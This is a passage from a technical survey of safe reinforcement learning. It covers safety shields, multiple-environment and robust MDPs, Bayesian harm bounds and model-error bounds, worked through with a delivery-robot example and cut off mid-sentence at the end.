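Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The specification requires that the tank never overflow or run dry and that the inflow valve keep each setting for at least three seconds. In the abstraction, between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 flow in when the valve is open. The monitor has 6 states and the abstraction has 100, one per litre, so the game has 600 states plus one for a violation and one for a failure of the abstraction. The resulting shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second could add 6 litres.

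Only the abstraction contains assumptions about the world. An engineer who thinks the inflow can reach 3 litres per second would change the abstraction and keep the specification. By the same arithmetic, the shield would then stop the valve from opening above 90 litres.

The guarantee depends on the abstraction being correct. The game counts any state in which the environment has done something the abstraction rules out as a win for the system, so the guarantee no longer holds after that. Suppose the shield is built for an inflow of at most 2 litres per second, the agent opens the valve at 93 litres, the real inflow is 3 litres per second, and nothing flows out. After one second the level is 96 litres, which the abstraction rules out. If the valve stays open for the required three seconds, the tank reaches 102 litres. Closing it early breaks the three-second rule. The error can be detected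 after one second, but by then no action is certain to keep both rules.

An abstraction that allows more behaviour than the real environment has is less dangerous, because the shield remains safe but blocks more than it has to. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction and the observations so far would make that action risky whatever the agent did next.

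In a longer preprint, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) describe two positions for a shield. It can act before the learner and list the safe actions, or act after the learner and correct unsafe choices. When the shield corrects a choice, the designer can penalise the blocked action or give it the reward for the substitute. Neither option guarantees that the learned policy avoids unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

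The 2018 experiments covered two grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and a small Pac-Man maze. Computing each shield took less than 7 seconds. In the maze, the shielded agent cleared the game from the first episode. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded agents also tended to learn faster, although in the grid with a moving obstacle only one version found the best path. In that version, the agent ranked three actions, the shield took the first safe one, and the agent received no penalty for blocked actions. The shield had an exact abstraction of the grid worlds, so those results show how a shield performs when its model is correct.

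### Shields that accept some risk

This kind of shield would be useless to the delivery robot. If q and c are both positive, either route could lead into the hazard, so the shield would block both. The robot would stay at the depot forever, satisfying the safety half of its rule but never making a delivery.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use probabilities instead. For each action, a program computes the lowest risk that is still achievable after taking it. The shield allows action a if

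f · risk(a) ≤ lowest risk of any available action,

where f is a number between 0 and 1. (The paper calls it δ, but it is not the tolerance.) At f = 1 only the safest actions remain, and at f = 0 the shield allows everything.

They tested this on Pac-Man and on a simulated warehouse with forklifts. They first estimated how the ghosts or other forklifts move by watching them in small arenas. The dots that Pac-Man collects affect the score but not the danger, so the model could omit them, which reduced it from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹² for a typical maze. They used a ten-step lookahead for the shield.

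Over 300 training episodes in the smallest maze, with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts, the share rose only from 1% to 7%. With four ghosts, the agent never won with or without the shield, although the shield improved its average score. Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the agent from being surrounded. In the warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16% to 71%.

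The shield loosened automatically when the agent stopped making progress. This helps learning, but it also makes the permitted risk depend on the agent's progress, which a designer with a fixed risk tolerance would not want.

Even without loosening, f does not set a limit on risk. If the robot under M2 cannot wait, the shield allows the short route on every trip when f = 0.1, for a risk of 0.1426, and never allows it when f = 0.2. No value of f corresponds to δ = 0.05. If the robot can wait, the lowest achievable probability of entering the hazard is zero, so every positive f blocks both routes. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can still lead to a violation with high probability, because the shield evaluates each action as if only the safest choices followed.

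*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any tolerance strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield can keep every agent within the tolerance without interfering with some safe agent.

The proof uses a start state that leads to one of two rooms, left or right, with equal probability. In each room, the agent can act safely or take a reckless action that is certain to end badly. Let the tolerance be 0.5. An agent that is reckless in only one room has a risk of 0.5, so the shield should not interfere. An agent that is reckless in both has a risk of 1, so the shield must stop it in at least one of them. But risk depends on all the possible runs, and the shield observes only one, so when the agent is reckless in the left room, the shield cannot determine whether it would also have been reckless in the right one.

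A shield can be designed around an assumption about the runs it doesn't observe. An optimistic shield is based on the assumption that the agent would have acted as safely as possible elsewhere, so it allows recklessness in both rooms and can exceed the tolerance. A pessimistic shield is based on the assumption that the agent would have acted as unsafely as possible, so it blocks recklessness in both. In the delivery example, the robot makes only one choice, at the start, so there are no choices elsewhere to make assumptions about. If the shield is given the probabilities with which the robot picks its route, both kinds allow the short route with probability up to 0.245, as the linear program does.

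Heck and colleagues also construct shields that are safe but less pessimistic. The construction starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and goes through a log of situations and proposed choices. It adds a choice to the permitted list if the worst policy allowed by the enlarged list stays within the tolerance. The order of the log affects which policies the shield allows. In the example, if recklessness in the left room comes first in the log, the shield allows it there and refuses it in the right room from then on.

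While the agent is running, the shield can also add to the actions it allows, but only between episodes. If it added them during an episode, it would allow reckless actions in the left room on runs that go left and in the right room on runs that go right, and the total risk would again be 1.

Their experiments compare shields in four small simulated environments. The table shows two cases with an agent trained only for reward. In one it manages a device's battery, and in the other it flies a delivery drone. Each cell gives the risk, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

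| Shield | Battery, tolerance 0.05 | Drone, tolerance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.479; all | 0.240; all |
| Allows only the safest actions | 0; 77% | 0; 21% |
| Allows a fixed increase in risk per action | 0.479; all | 0.240; all |
| Built from a log | 0.050; 85% | 0.200; 66% |
| Built between episodes | 0.047; 84% | 0.160; 54% |

The shield with a fixed increase per action is a variant of the one by Jansen and colleagues. In these two cases it changed nothing, although the agent exceeded the tolerance. The constructed shields stayed within the tolerance and allowed more than the strictest shield did. However, they require a complete and correct MDP, and their guarantee holds only within that model.

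### Learning the model behind the shield

If the probabilities aren't known in advance, the shield has to use estimates while the agent gathers data. In the method of Hasanbeig and colleagues, the agent can see the labels of nearby states and starts with a rough model of its own movements, which it updates after each step. Before acting, it calculates each action's probability of leading to a violation within the next few steps, assuming the worst choices after that action, and rules out actions above a critical level. At first it considers only the safest of the remaining actions. As it visits a state more often, it allows more actions there and looks fewer steps ahead.

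They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid where the robot had to cross a narrow bridge between unsafe areas. Each move had an 85% chance of going as intended and otherwise took the robot to a random neighbouring cell, but the robot's initial model assumed every move would succeed. Over 500 training episodes, 36.48% ended in an unsafe state without the method and 0% with it. Over 20,000 episodes of a Pac-Man game with four ghosts, the share was 52.69% without the method and 10.77% with it.

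The agent coped with a wrong initial model, but it had help from the designers. They deliberately set the critical level, 0.82, close to the true 85% and matched the robot's range of vision to the width of the bridge. They advise more cautious settings for unknown environments, but the experiment does not show how well those would work.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The program counts transitions during training, turns the counts into an interval for each probability, and recomputes the shield as the intervals shrink. A robust shield uses the least favourable values in the intervals, and an optimistic shield uses the most favourable ones. If an action has a 10% to 30% chance of leading to an unsafe state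 and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks it and the optimistic one allows it.

Suppose the delivery robot has data on 100 crossings of icy cells, with one slip. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools that Brorholt and colleagues use, gives a 95% interval for q from almost 0 to about 0.15. At the upper end, the short route has a risk of about 38%, so a robust shield with a limit of 5% blocks it. The robot then collects no more data about the ice, so the interval never shrinks. An optimistic shield lets the robot continue and learn, but until the interval narrows, the true risk of the route it takes may be far above the limit.

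## What happens when people disagree about the world?

Suppose M1 (q = 0.01, c = 0.05) and M2 (q = 0.05, c = 0.02) from the planning example belong to two engineers. The first worries more about the road crossing and the second about the ice. The engineers share the rule and the tolerance δ = 0.05, but the robot can follow only one plan.

A multiple-environment MDP describes this situation with one set of states, one set of actions, one initial state and a finite list of candidate world models. One model is true and stays true for the whole run. The agent sees which state it is in but not which model is true. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2018; first presented in 2014) introduced the idea with the example of a treatment guideline that has to work for two populations of patients, when doctors may be unable to tell which population a patient belongs to.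 *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) mentions the case in which several experts each contribute their own version of the dynamics.

The planner combines the same monitor with every candidate, so each policy has one risk per candidate model instead of a single risk.

### Worst case or average

Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, compare two ways to turn this list of risks into one number. Write r_e(π) for the risk of policy π under model e. The worst-case reading, which they call universal, takes the largest:

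max over e of r_e(π).

The average reading, which they call prior, starts from a belief b that gives each model a weight b(e), with the weights adding up to one:

Σ b(e) · r_e(π).

(They work with the probability of satisfying the rule, so their worst case is a minimum.)

For the robot, let w be the weight on M1 and 1 − w the weight on M2.

| | Risk of the short route | Risk of the long route |
|---|---|---|
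| M1 | 0.0297 | 0.05 |
| M2 | 0.1426 | 0.02 |
| Average, w = 0.5 | 0.086 | 0.035 |
| Average, w = 0.9 | 0.041 | 0.047 |
| Worst case | 0.1426 | 0.05 |

The tolerance excludes the short route at w = 0.5 and allows it at w = 0.9, with the switch at w = 0.82. If the designer lets the robot choose at random, someone with w = 0.5 can send it along the short route on 29% of trips, for a mean time of 6.5 minutes. The worst-case reading gives the same plan as M2 alone, which uses the short route on 24.5% of trips and has a mean time of 6.8 minutes.

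*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) points out that an average can hide a bad result under one model. With w = 0.9 the robot takes the short route every time, and if M2 is true, one trip in seven goes wrong. An average risk of r does limit the risk under model e to at most r/b(e), but this bound is weak when the weight b(e) is small. For M2 it is 0.041/0.1, or 41%.

The worst-case reading needs no weights, but it depends heavily on who can add a model to the list. Suppose a third engineer adds a model with q = c = 0.1. The long route then has a worst-case risk of 0.1 and the short route 0.27, so no plan is acceptable and the robot stays in the depot. Under the average reading, a designer who gives the new model a weight of 5% and splits the rest equally finds a risk of 0.038 for the long route and still accepts it.

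The two readings agree when the tolerance is zero, because a policy's average risk is zero exactly when its risk is zero under every candidate model with positive weight. Bordais and Raskin show that the same holds for risks arbitrarily close to zero. People who insist on either standard have to agree on which models are possible, but not on how plausible each one is.

### The least favourable belief

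Choosing the worst case looks like a way to avoid putting probabilities on models. Bordais and Raskin prove that it leads to the same number as one particular choice of probabilities. The worst-case value of a multiple-environment MDP equals the infimum of its average values over all beliefs. In terms of risk, this means

min over π of max over e of r_e(π) = max over b of min over π of Σ b(e) · r_e(π).

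(Strictly, these are infima and suprema, because a best policy need not exist.) On the left, the designer looks for the policy with the lowest worst-case risk. On the right, the designer first finds the lowest achievable average risk for each belief, then looks for the belief for which this risk is highest.

For the first side, if the robot takes the short route with probability x, its risk is 0.05 − 0.0203x under M1 and 0.02 + 0.1226x under M2. The first falls with x and the second rises, so the larger of the two is lowest where they are equal, which is 0.0457 at x = 0.21. For the other side, if a planner gives M1 probability w, the short route has a risk of 0.1426 − 0.1129w and the long route has a risk of 0.02 + 0.03w. The planner takes the route with the smaller risk, and that risk is highest at w = 0.858, where both routes again have a risk of 0.0457.

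The least favourable belief is the one that doesn't help the planner choose between the routes. It leans strongly towards M1, even though the largest number in the table belongs to M2. A planner who is nearly sure of M2 takes the long route and has a risk of only about 0.02.

One half of the proof uses the fact that an average is never larger than the largest of the values being averaged. So for any belief, the lowest average risk is at most the lowest worst-case risk. For the other half, Bordais and Raskin use a game in which the designer picks a lottery over policies and an opponent picks a belief over models. Because there are finitely many models, a version of von Neumann's minimax theorem applies, and the resulting risk is the same whoever chooses first.

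The last step is to replace the lottery with a single policy. After each history, this policy picks each action with the probability that the lottery would give it, given which policies the history makes more likely. The world model's factors in the probability of a history are the same for every policy in the lottery, so they cancel when the designer compares the policies. The single policy is therefore the same in every candidate model, and the agent can follow it without knowing which model is true.

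The theorem equates two numbers but doesn't guarantee that the same policies achieve both. At w = 0.858, always taking the short route, always taking the long route and every mixture of the two all achieve the lowest average risk. Only the mixture with x = 0.21 keeps the risk at 0.0457 under both models. A designer who computes the least favourable belief and then picks any optimal policy for it may get one with a risk of 0.1426 under one of the models.

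### How evidence changes the permitted plan

Under the average reading, the belief changes as the agent gains experience. When action a takes it from s to s′, Bayes' rule gives each model the new weight

b′(e) = b(e) · P_e(s, a, s′) / Σ b(f) · P_f(s, a, s′),

where the sum runs over all models f. Models that made the observed step more probable gain weight. Steps that all the models consider equally probable, such as driving down a dry corridor, change nothing.

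Start from w = 0.5 and suppose that the robot crosses fifty icy cells elsewhere in the city without slipping. This has probability 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605 under M1 and 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.077 under M2, so the new weight is

w = 0.605 / (0.605 + 0.077) = 0.887.

The average risk of the short route falls from 0.086 to 0.042, which is within the tolerance. The formula, the labelling and δ have not changed, but the robot, which had to take the long route yesterday, may now take the short one.

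A single slip would reverse this, because a slip is five times as likely under M2. It would bring w back to 0.61 and the risk of the short route to 0.074. The robot would then need another 26 clean cells before it could use the short route again.

The same evidence also brings people closer together. If one engineer starts at w = 0.9 and the other at w = 0.5, the fifty clean cells move them to 0.986 and 0.887. Bordais and Raskin give a bound on how much the remaining gap can matter. The total variation distance between two beliefs is half the sum of the differences between their weights,

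d(b, b′) = ½ Σ |b(e) − b′(e)|,

and the lowest achievable average risk changes by at most d(b, b′) when the belief changes from b to b′. With two models, the distance is just the difference in w, so it falls here from 0.4 to 0.1.

For any policy π, the average risk under b′ minus the average risk under b is the sum of (b′(e) − b(e)) · r_e(π) over all models e. Every r_e(π) lies between 0 and 1, so this sum cannot exceed the total weight gained by the models that b′ weights more heavily than b, which is d(b, b′). The bound therefore holds for every policy, including the best one.

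The bound applies to any temporal rule and any number of states, and it is usually loose. The engineers' estimates for the short route differed by 0.045 at first and by 0.011 after the fifty cells. However, the bound limits only how much their risk estimates can differ, not how much their plans can. If the robot may not choose at random, someone with w = 0.819 forbids the short route and someone with w = 0.821 permits it, although their risk estimates differ by only 0.0002.

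Evidence can rule a model out or only make it unlikely. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, illustrate this with two card games. In the first, one card is missing from a deck of 52, and the player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as desired before guessing which card it is. Each card that turns up is ruled out, so a player who waits until 51 different cards have appeared wins with probability 1. In the second game, the deck contains a duplicate of one card, which the player must identify. The player can guess the card that appears most often and win with a probability as close to 1 as desired, but never exactly 1, because a different card may appear most often in any finite sample.

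The robot's problem resembles the second game. Both M1 and M2 allow slips and clean crossings, so no amount of data can rule out either model. If M2 is true, there is a 7.7% chance that the robot crosses fifty cells without a slip and becomes confident in the wrong model.

### Plans that include learning

A policy may look at the history, so it can include a test. Suppose the robot can first cross fifty icy cells in a yard where slipping does no harm, and that it takes the short route only if it doesn't slip. Under M1 it passes the test 60.5% of the time, and the total risk is

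0.605 × 0.0297 + 0.395 × 0.05 = 0.038.

Under M2 it passes 7.7% of the time, so the risk is 0.029. The worst-case risk is therefore 0.038, compared with 0.0457 for the best plan without a test.

A designer who uses the worst case has to approve the whole plan in advance and stick to it. The plan that looked best at the start depends on taking the short route once the robot has passed the test. But M2 is still on the list at that point, so a designer who recalculates the worst case finds a risk of 0.1426 for the short route and forbids it. Minimising the average risk avoids this conflict, since the updated belief of 0.887 also favours the short route.

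Learning also makes the best policies complicated. Raskin and Sankur describe an example in which the agent keeps observing the outcomes of one action until chance moves it to a state where it must bet on one of two models. The best policy bets on the model that makes the whole history more probable, which requires a tally that can grow without limit. Raskin and Sankur prove that no policy with finite memory does as well. They also show that randomising can be necessary, which the robot's 21% confirms.

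### How hard the computation is

Comparing two routes under two models takes only a little arithmetic, but large problems are much harder than planning with one model. Raskin and Sankur showed that, for two models, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether some policy has zero risk under both. Deciding whether some policy keeps the risk under both within a positive tolerance is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

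Later work allowed any number of models. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen, van der Vegt and Junges, 2024) covers Rabin objectives, which can express every LTL formula once a planner has added the monitor's state. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, though this may take exponential time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class.

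| Question | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Can a policy be certain to reach a target under every model? | PSPACE-complete | van der Vegt and colleagues |
| Can a policy have zero risk under every model, for any Rabin objective? | PSPACE-complete | Suilen and colleagues |
| Can the risk come arbitrarily close to zero under every model? | PSPACE-complete; polynomial time for a fixed number of models | Chatterjee and colleagues |
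| What is the lowest worst-case risk, up to a chosen error? | doubly exponential memory | Chatterjee and colleagues |
| The same question, with a better algorithm | exponential memory, or polynomial if the probabilities are written in unary | Bordais and Raskin |

In unary, a probability of 1/1000 takes about a thousand symbols to write rather than a few digits, so the better result applies to inputs whose probabilities don't have very large denominators.

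Bordais and Raskin's algorithm uses both results described above. It follows the belief through the possible histories. They prove that after enough steps on which the models differ, at least one model is very likely to have a weight close to zero, whatever the policy does. The algorithm then deletes a model with a small weight and gives its weight to another. By the total variation bound, the error is at most the deleted weight. The algorithm repeats this until only one model is left, and what remains is an ordinary planning problem. To find the worst case, it evaluates a fine grid of beliefs and keeps the least favourable. Checking only the grid is enough because the bound guarantees that the beliefs between grid points are not much worse.

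All this relies on the agent never losing what it has learned about the model. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the state is hidden and can keep changing, so an agent can lose track of it again, and most of the corresponding problems are undecidable. Robots with poor sensors may be uncertain about both the model and the state. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) computes worst-case policies for finite lists of POMDPs, and is also motivated by disagreement among experts.

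### Ranges instead of lists

Engineers often have a range in mind, such as a slip probability between 1% and 5%. A robust MDP represents this uncertainty as a set of world models, which may be infinite, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the best worst case over the set. The most common version is the interval MDP, which gives each transition a lower and an upper bound and includes every choice of probabilities within those bounds that sums to one. *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-Regular Properties in Bounded-Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies interval MDPs to temporal rules.

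The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses a definition in which each transition is either impossible under every model in the set or has a positive lower bound on its probability. The same transitions are therefore possible under every model, so the same policies are certain to avoid the hazard.

Interval MDPs are rectangular, so the worst case for one state and action does not depend on the worst case for any other. A program can therefore work backwards from the end, as in ordinary planning. At each step it gives every successor its lower-bound probability, then assigns the leftover probability to the most dangerous successors first. Without rectangularity, the problem is NP-hard in general. Ou and Bi (2024) give a new proof of this in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, and note that assuming rectangularity makes the problem manageable but the answers conservative.

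In the robot example, suppose q ranges from 0.01 to 0.05 and c from 0.02 to 0.05. The set then includes a model with q = 0.05 and c = 0.05, although neither engineer believes that both dangers are high at once. The worst-case risk of the mixture with x = 0.21 rises from 0.0457 on the list of two models to 0.069. Every plan that ever uses the short route now has a worst-case risk above 0.05, so the robot takes 8 minutes on every trip instead of an average of 6.8.

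In the standard treatment, the worst case can also be different at every step, so the planner can infer nothing about the next cell from a clean crossing of this one. Neither the fifty clean cells nor fifty thousand would change the plan. Raskin and Sankur object to this independence because it ignores what the agent learns along the way, so its guarantees tend to be too pessimistic.

The right kind of set depends on whether the ice has the same slip probability everywhere and at all times. If it does, their criticism is fair. But if the ice freezes overnight and thaws by noon, or a shaded cell is much more slippery than a sunny one, fifty clean cells elsewhere are weak evidence, and the list of two models makes the robot overconfident.

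*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) offers a partial remedy. In its example, a drone flies in wind that does not react to the drone's choices, so preparing only for the worst wind at every moment may be too cautious. When several policies share the same worst case, the paper selects one that no other policy dominates. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well under every model in the set and better under some. This selection does not reduce worst-case performance, but it doesn't make the worst case less pessimistic either. Other work shrinks the set of models. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field, covers several types of set that are not fully rectangular.

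### Bounds on harm under an unknown model

Averaging people's estimates of harm gives too little weight to a minority that happens to be right, but if we use the highest estimate, one unreasonable person can block any action. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for something in between. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data, one of whom is right. Acting on the most pessimistic member's estimate is always safe, but members whose theories fit the data badly should have less influence. They want a check before each action that blocks it if the probability of harm under the true model might be too high.

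The first result covers observations that are independent and come from one fixed distribution. The cautious theory is the one with the largest product of current weight and predicted probability of harm. After some finite number of observations, the true probability of harm is never higher than the cautious theory's estimate. The result doesn't specify this number, so a user can't tell whether the guarantee has started to apply.

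The second result does not need independence and holds from the start, but only with probability at least 1 − ε, where the user chooses ε. The method ranks the theories by their current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than ε times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − ε the method never drops the true theory. The highest estimate among the remaining theories is then an upper bound on the true probability of harm at every moment.

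The proof uses one divided by the weight of the true theory. If the data come from that theory, this quantity does not increase on average. A non-negative quantity that does not increase on average has at most an ε chance of ever reaching 1/ε times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − ε, the weight of the true theory stays above ε times its prior weight, which is enough to keep it in the set.

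We can start again at w = 0.5 and count how many icy cells the robot has to cross without slipping before each method permits the short route. The third row uses ε = 0.1 and α = 0.049.

| Method | Clean cells needed |
|---|---|
| Average risk at most 0.05 | 37 |
| Risk under the cautious theory at most 0.05 | 39 |
| Highest risk among the remaining theories at most 0.05 | 72 |
| Worst case over M1 and M2, worked out afresh | never |

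The third method requires about twice as much evidence as the average does, but if M2 is true, the chance that the robot ever discards it is less than 10%. That tradeoff seems reasonable with only two candidates.

The caution needed for a guarantee rises quickly with the number of theories. Bengio and colleagues tested the checks on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm's average payout depended on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, and the machine exploded if a payout exceeded a threshold. All 1,024 possible lists had the same prior weight, so a 90% guarantee requires an α below 0.0001. The check refused almost everything when α was close to 0, but when α was close to 1 it rarely refused anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than a check based on the plain average.

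Their limit also applies to single actions, whereas δ applies to whole runs. They note that 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of an explosion, give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. To keep the risk of a whole run below δ, a designer has to set a much lower limit for each action or apply the check to complete plans.

Both results assume that the theories form a finite or countable list and that the true one is on it with a positive prior weight. They also assume that the weights are exact, and Bengio and colleagues list the errors of learned approximations among the open problems. (They let theories differ about what counts as harm as well, so that part of the standard itself becomes uncertain.)

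### When the true model is not on the list

If the true model is not among the candidates, Bayes' rule still divides all the weight among them. Bengio and colleagues note that with independent data, the weight ends up on the candidates with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. Relative entropy measures how badly a candidate predicts. It is the average, over data from the true model, of log(true probability / candidate's probability).

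Suppose the true slip probability is 0.02. M1, with 0.01, is closer to it than M2 in this sense. After the robot crosses 1,000 icy cells and slips on 20, the expected number, its belief in M1 is 99.97%, and more data would only raise it. The robot estimates the risk of the short route at just under 3%, but the true risk is 5.9%, which is over the tolerance.

Evidence about ice also changes what the robot believes about traffic. In the list of two models, safe ice always comes with a dangerous crossing, so clean cells push the estimate of c towards 0.05 even if the robot has never observed the road. Perhaps neither engineer meant to claim this connection. A longer list that combines several values of q with several values of c removes it and makes it more likely that some candidate is close to the truth. But adding candidates leaves less prior weight for each, which weakens the harm bounds,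 and it also makes the planning problem larger.

A designer can also test whether any candidate model fits the data. The weights only compare candidates with each other, so a model that fits badly can still get a weight of 99.97% if the others fit worse. Under M1, 20 or more slips in 1,000 cells would happen only about 0.3% of the time, and under M2, 20 or fewer would be far less likely still. A routine check would warn the engineers that both models are wrong, though here only after several hundred cells.

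Unlike a list, the range from 0.01 to 0.05 includes values that neither engineer proposed, such as 0.02. This is a good reason to accept the pessimism of ranges when nobody trusts the list. But a range fails in the same way as a list if the truth lies outside it.

The most direct precaution is to reserve some probability for "none of the above" and assume that everything goes wrong in that case. With 1% reserved, the risk of the short route after fifty clean cells is 0.99 × 0.042 + 0.01 = 0.052, and the robot has to take the long route again. With 0.5% reserved, the risk is 0.047 and the short route is allowed. Engineers can't use the data on the fifty cells to decide how much to reserve, because an unspecified model makes no predictions to compare with the data. Two engineers who agree on everything else can therefore still disagree about this amount.

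## How far can a small error in the world model move the risk?

The two engineers' slip probabilities differ by 4 percentage points, and their risk estimates for the short route differ by 11. The difference in risk is limited because the route has only three icy cells. Under a rule with no time limit, a disagreement too small to notice can move the risk from 0 to 1, as a tiny change of policy can.

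Suppose the robot has reached the desk and must stay there forever, so the rule is G g. Let p be the probability that a robot at the desk is still there one minute later. The probability that it stays for n minutes is then pⁿ. One engineer thinks p is exactly 1. The other thinks vibrations have a one-in-a-million chance per minute of shaking the robot off its spot, so p = 1 − 10⁻⁶.

| Minutes | Risk if p = 1 | Risk if p = 1 − 10⁻⁶ |
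|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.632 |
| 10,000,000 | 0 | 0.99995 |
| no limit | 0 | 1 |

The engineers still differ only about the risk, but here the difference covers its whole range.

Littman and colleagues use this to show how fragile planning becomes. Their agent has two actions, a₁ and a₂, which keep it in a good state with probabilities p₁ and p₂ per step. If one probability is 1 and the other is slightly less, only the action with probability 1 is any good. If both are below 1, the agent is certain to fail whatever it does.

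In an example by Alur and colleagues, a tiny error leads a planner to the worst action. In the real world, a₁ keeps the agent safe forever and a₂ leads straight to a violation. In the planner's model, a₁ has a one-in-a-million chance of a violation at each step, and a₂ has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a state that is safe forever. Repeating a₁ is then certain to cause a violation eventually, so the planner picks a₂ for its tiny chance of staying safe. A planner with a 5% tolerance would do less damage, because it would find no acceptable policy in this model.

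This is consistent with the earlier result that the average risk changes smoothly with the weights on fixed candidate models. With weight w on p = 1 and the rest on p = 1 − 10⁻⁶, the average risk is 1 − w. The jump appears when someone replaces a candidate with a close neighbour. These two models are almost identical over one minute, but over unlimited time the model with p = 1 gives the trace {g} {g} {g} … probability 1, while the other gives it probability 0.

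An engineer who spreads belief evenly over all values of p from 0.99 to 1 puts zero weight on p = 1 exactly, so the average risk is 1. Years without a slip would not lower that risk, because Bayes' rule can't raise a weight of zero.

### Errors that build up step by step

If the rule has a deadline, there is a simple limit on how much damage a wrong model can do. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the model's next-state probabilities and the true ones, over all states and actions. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use the overlap of two distributions, which is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for each outcome. It equals 1 minus the total variation distance. They show that at least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap survives each step. Both models start in the same state, where the overlap is 1, so after n steps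 it is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The same holds for the product of the MDP and the monitor, whose states also include the history if the policy uses it. If the rule has a horizon of n steps, the monitor reaches its verdict within n steps, so the risks under the two models differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 10⁻⁴ and n = 1,000, the risks differ by at most 0.095. For n = 10,000, they can differ by as much as 0.632.

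The robot at the desk reaches this bound exactly when one model has p = 1 and the other has p = 1 − ε, so no tighter general bound exists. On the short route, the bound is 0.115 for ε = 0.04, and the true difference is 0.113. On the long route, the bound of 0.216 is much too high, because the formula allows for an error of 0.03 in each of the 8 minutes, while the engineers differ by that much at only one crossing.

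A planner can subtract the bound from the tolerance. With ε = 10⁻⁴ and a deadline of 20 minutes, the bound is 0.002, so any plan with an estimated risk of up to 0.048 has a true risk within δ = 0.05. With a horizon of 1,000 minutes, the bound is larger than the tolerance, so even a plan with an estimated risk of 0 is not guaranteed to be within δ.

### Why discounted rewards are less fragile

Discounted rewards need no deadline, thanks to a result called the simulation lemma. Informally, a planner that wants near-optimal behaviour in the real environment can get it from any model that is accurate enough. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) restates the lemma as a bound on the error in a policy's value. If two models have the same rewards and their transition probabilities differ by at most ε in total variation, the expected returns of any policy differ by at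 most

γ ε V_max / (1 − γ),

where V_max is the highest possible return. Dividing by V_max puts returns on a scale from 0 to 1, like risks. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 10⁻⁴, the error on this scale is at most 0.0099, however long the run lasts. By the time the two models have drifted far apart, the discounted rewards hardly count.

The usual proof adds a new error of the same size at every step, even after the total exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the model's distribution overlaps with the true one, which gives the exact limit. For non-negative rewards on the same scale, that limit is γε/(1 − γ + γε).

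| γ | ε | Usual bound | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0098 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.497 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 9.99 | 0.909 |
| 0.999999 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.990 |

They also show that a planner that uses the wrong model loses at most twice this amount compared with the best policy. The factor is two because the model may overrate the chosen policy and underrate the best one.

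As γ approaches 1, the exact bound approaches 1 for every positive ε. G g is like this limiting case because sliding off in the millionth minute breaks the rule just as much as sliding off in the first, so the run lasts long enough for any error, however small, to matter.

### What no learner can guarantee

If the model is learned from data, the user will want to know how much data is enough. The standard guarantee is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The user picks an accuracy α and a failure probability β. With probability at least 1 − β, the algorithm must return a policy whose chance of satisfying the rule is within α of the best achievable. The number of samples it needs, N, may depend on α, β, the rule, and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities.

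Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is efficiently learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that whether any trace satisfies it can be determined within a fixed number of steps. The rule (¬h) U g is therefore not efficiently learnable, but it becomes so with a 20-minute deadline.

Their proof uses the pair of MDPs described earlier, in which the actions that lead to the target and to the dead end swap roles. Each action leaves the start state with only a small probability d per step and otherwise changes nothing. Until the learner has observed a departure, its data look the same in both MDPs. Any policy's probabilities of reaching the target in the two MDPs add up to 1, so no policy can be close to perfect in both. Without a departure, the learner therefore has at most a 50% chance of success in at least one of them. The probability of no departure in N tries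 is at least (1 − d)ᴺ, so a PAC algorithm needs

½(1 − d)ᴺ ≤ β, or N ≥ log(2β)/log(1 − d).

For β = 0.1, this gives:

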